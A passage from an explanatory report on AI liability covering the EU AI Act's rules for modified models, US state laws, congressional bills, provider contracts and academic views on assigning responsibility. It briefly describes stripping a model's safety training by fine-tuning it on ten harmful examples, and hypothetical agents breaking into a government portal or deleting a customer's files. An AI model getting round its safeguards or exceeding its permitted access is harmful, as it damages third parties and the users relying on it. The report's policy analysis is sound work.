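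A new provider usually has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and manage the risks. The Commission justifies this by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effect of such large changes.

The criterion measures the effort that goes into modifying a model, but a small modification can be dangerous. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Doing the same to a powerful model would greatly change its risks while staying far below the one-third threshold. The European Commission could still treat whoever did this as a provider, because the criterion is only indicative. But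 the Commission's *General FAQ* gives firms the impression that crossing the threshold is the only way to become one. Neither document is binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can give the final interpretation.

The guidelines also leave open who has modified a model when a customer uploads training examples and the training runs on the developer's computers. A footnote suggests that control over the model's weights may be an important factor. If the weights never leave the developer, the developer may be the modifier, even though the customer chose the examples. ATF reasoned similarly about mills that customers operated on a shop's premises.

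### What applies now

The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 25, which were due to start in August 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to the lack of technical standards for providers to check their systems against.

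The ban on intimate images and child abuse material took effect on December 2, 2026. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For another year, the EU will regulate the company that trained a hiring tool's underlying model but will not regulate the tool itself as a high-risk system. Ordinary discrimination law covers the employer in the meantime.

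The amendments also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, which affects the automated workshop. If P, D and C were in Europe, P would be the provider of the model. D would be both provider and deployer of the system that runs the mill, because it built the service under its own name and uses it. D's safety duties would come from the EU's machinery rules, and the Commission must add AI requirements to those rules by August 2028. C, buying for himself, would have no role. None of these duties would lead anyone to check whether the part was a gun, so that question would fall under firearms law.

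### American state laws

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, limits the defences available in court instead of assigning tasks in advance. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed somebody cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person was more at fault.

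AB 316 does not specify whether the provider, deployer or user is liable. All three can be defendants, and a court can divide the damages among them. The statute rules out only the defense that nobody is responsible because the machine decided. A provider sued over an agent's break-in can no longer blame the agent, but it can argue that the customer gave the agent a password and told it to be quick. The statute covers only civil claims, so it would not help a prosecutor who has to prove that somebody intended the break-in.

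Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, came closer to the European approach. It covered AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers and deployers each had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. The developer had to tell deployers about the system's data, limitations and known harmful uses. The deployer had to assess the system every year, tell people when it was using AI to make decisions about them, explain unfavourable decisions and offer an appeal. A firm that intentionally and substantially modified a system counted as its developer.

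Under those terms, Mobley could have complained to the state about both Workday and the employers without claiming that either was the other's agent, though only the attorney general could have enforced the Act. Business groups thought the duties too heavy, and the governor signed the bill with reservations. In an August 2025 special session, legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the Act's start from February to June 30, 2026. The 2024 text is therefore better evidence of how an American legislature would divide the duties than of how that division works in practice.

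Other states have focused on the developers of the most powerful models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares laws in California, New York and Illinois that require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. These laws set developers' duties for their own models but don't divide responsibility between developers and their customers.

### Proposals in Congress

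Congress has not passed a general law on the subject, but its members proposed several in late 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. A duty of care would require companies to behave reasonably, as negligence law already requires of most people. Combined with the override, it might have left victims worse off in states with stricter rules.

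In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help people sue an AI developer even if they are not its customers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the outline of a bipartisan AI safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). It appears to be the proposal now called the SAFE AI Act.

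The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, describes the bill in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act share some of the SAFE AI Act's other features, such as a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

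The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would change the outcome in the hardest cases about agents. If a customer's hosted agent broke into a government portal while looking for spending figures, the developer would have to pay the portal's owner, regardless of whether the developer or the customer legally counted as having accessed it. If the customer had asked for the break-in, it would no longer be unintended, at least on his part, and under ordinary law he would be the intruder and the agent his tool.

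Two words in that rule will need defining. "Unintended" could refer to the developer's intention or the customer's. A developer never intends a customer's crime, so if only its intention counted, it would be liable for every deliberate misuse of its model. "Developer" is hard to define when a deployer has fine-tuned the model or removed its restrictions. Keeping the original developer liable would make it responsible for changes it may never have seen, but if any modification transferred liability, it would be easy to shed. The European third-of-compute criterion would not help much, since it would leave the original developer liable for the ten harmful examples.

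A rule confined to third parties also does not cover the customer whose own files the agent deletes. That seems right up to a point, because the customer, unlike the portal's owner, has a contract with someone. None of the three bills is law, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

### What the contracts add

AI companies divide the same duties by contract. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, credit, housing and medicine without human review. When the results of similar uses go to consumers, Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires a qualified person to review them and the business to disclose that it used AI. Both companies leave the review to the customer, who knows what the decision is about, just as the AI Act has the deployer appoint the overseer.

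These clauses may protect the providers less under Article 25 than they seem to. A provider avoids the duty to help a new provider only if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A policy that allows automated hiring as long as a person checks the results permits a high-risk use. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably need a plainer prohibition, which would lose them customers.

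Indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal losses, determine who bears the cost of a claim. Under both companies' standard business terms in 2025, the provider defended a paying customer against claims that the service or its training data infringed copyright. The promise had exceptions, for example where the customer's own material or modifications caused the infringement, or where the customer knew or should have known about it. In return, the customer covered the provider against claims arising from the customer's inputs or breaches of the terms.

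It makes sense for the provider to take on copyright risk, because a model may contain a song before any customer uses it, as GEMA's case showed, and customers cannot inspect the training data. The provider's promise to cover copyright claims does not extend to an agent's break-in or a biased shortlist, so a customer that doesn't negotiate better terms may have to cover its own losses and possibly some of the provider's.

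Contracts bind only the parties who sign them. A rejected job applicant has no claim under OpenAI's policies, and he can't know from a customer's promise of human review whether anyone looked at his application. Drug makers' quality agreements likewise divide the work but don't transfer the legal duty. An indemnity is worth only what the firm behind it can pay, which matters when a large provider relies on the promise of a ten-person start-up.

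Providers use identity checks to decide who can be a customer. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations that want some of its advanced models to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document. In February 2026 it began giving verified security professionals wider access to its models' hacking capabilities, which help them find weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would not serve companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported countries such as China. BIS adopted a similar ownership rule for chip designers and data-centre tenants, but Anthropic applied its rule to customers who would receive only a model's answers.

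### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Most of the academic debate over AI liability applies this idea, but people who accept it disagree about which party that is.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil places responsibility primarily on the provider. He proposes strict liability for harm from dangerous AI systems, and punitive damages for conduct that risked a disaster too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. The provider trains the model, decides how long to test it and can change it for every customer at once, while a hospital that finds a fault can fix only its own use. Under strict liability, courts also don't have to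 decide which precautions were reasonable in a field where practice changes every few months.

Making the provider liable for everything creates the problem that ATF avoided with its control test. A company liable for whatever anyone does with its general-purpose tool will refuse harmless jobs along with harmful ones, or withdraw from customers it can't check, and it can do nothing about a deployer who ignores its instructions. Weil's side can reply that the provider will charge riskier customers more, require better precautions by contract and buy insurance. That is plausible for a hosted model sold to a hospital, but much less so for an open-weight model, whose developer has no customer to charge and can't update the copies.

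*Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), by Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer, argues that regulation should concentrate on concrete high-risk applications and not on the pre-trained model. Otherwise, a model's developer would have to assess every possible use of the model. A hospital, for example, knows whether its patients are elderly, whether its night shift is short of staff and whether its nurses tend to accept whatever the screen suggests, but a developer can't learn this from its own tests.

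A hospital can't see why the model fails, and a small one can't afford to find out. The three authors accept this and want minimum standards for all such models, as well as duties on developers and deployers to cooperate. The AI Act has moved in that direction. Its amended Article 25 requires providers to hand over the documents a deployer would need to carry its share of the duties. Until those requirements start in 2027, nobody will have good evidence of whether deployers can do much with the documents.

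The argument for holding the user responsible is that harmful and harmless requests can be identical. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a phishing email may read exactly like an ordinary business email, and that the request to write it doesn't show what link the sender will attach. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in the filters of email services. They are writing about where to put defences, and placing the legal duty on the sender is a further step. That step is easy to justify for deliberate crimes, because the sender knows what the link does and a law can punish him without requiring the provider to guess.

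Agents weaken this argument, because the user may not have chosen the harmful act. Gerhard Wagner, a German law professor, argued in *Robot Liability* (2018) that as machines become autonomous, control shifts from users to manufacturers, and liability should shift with it. A user who asks for a cheap train ticket has no more control over how the agent gets it than a passenger has over a taxi's brakes. The user can still choose how much access to give the agent, so it is reasonable to hold him responsible for handing over his employer's passwords. The SAFE AI Act's distinction therefore looks about right, since it makes the user responsible for what he intended and the developer responsible for what neither intended. It works less well when a deployer sets up an agent carelessly, because the deployer may have been the party able to prevent the harm by changing one setting.

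Users also have to be identifiable before the law can punish or deter them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies identify customers who buy enough computing to train the most advanced models, much as banks identify account holders. In January 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a broader rule requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report some large training runs. That rule doesn't appear to have become final.

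Verifying a customer's identity doesn't reveal what they intend to do. The Sophgo order came from a real company with a real address, and a qualified security researcher can ask a model for the same attack code as a thief. Determined customers can also borrow an identity or spread their purchases over several providers. Identity checks still make it possible to trace a customer after something goes wrong and to bar them from other services.

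Identity checks burden people with good reasons not to give their names, such as a journalist in a dictatorship or a woman asking how to leave a violent husband. Egan and Heim would apply the checks only at very large scale, and OpenAI's scheme for security work applies them only to a dangerous skill, so both leave ordinary questions alone. Neither approach works for an open-weight model on the user's own computer, where there is no account and nobody to check it.
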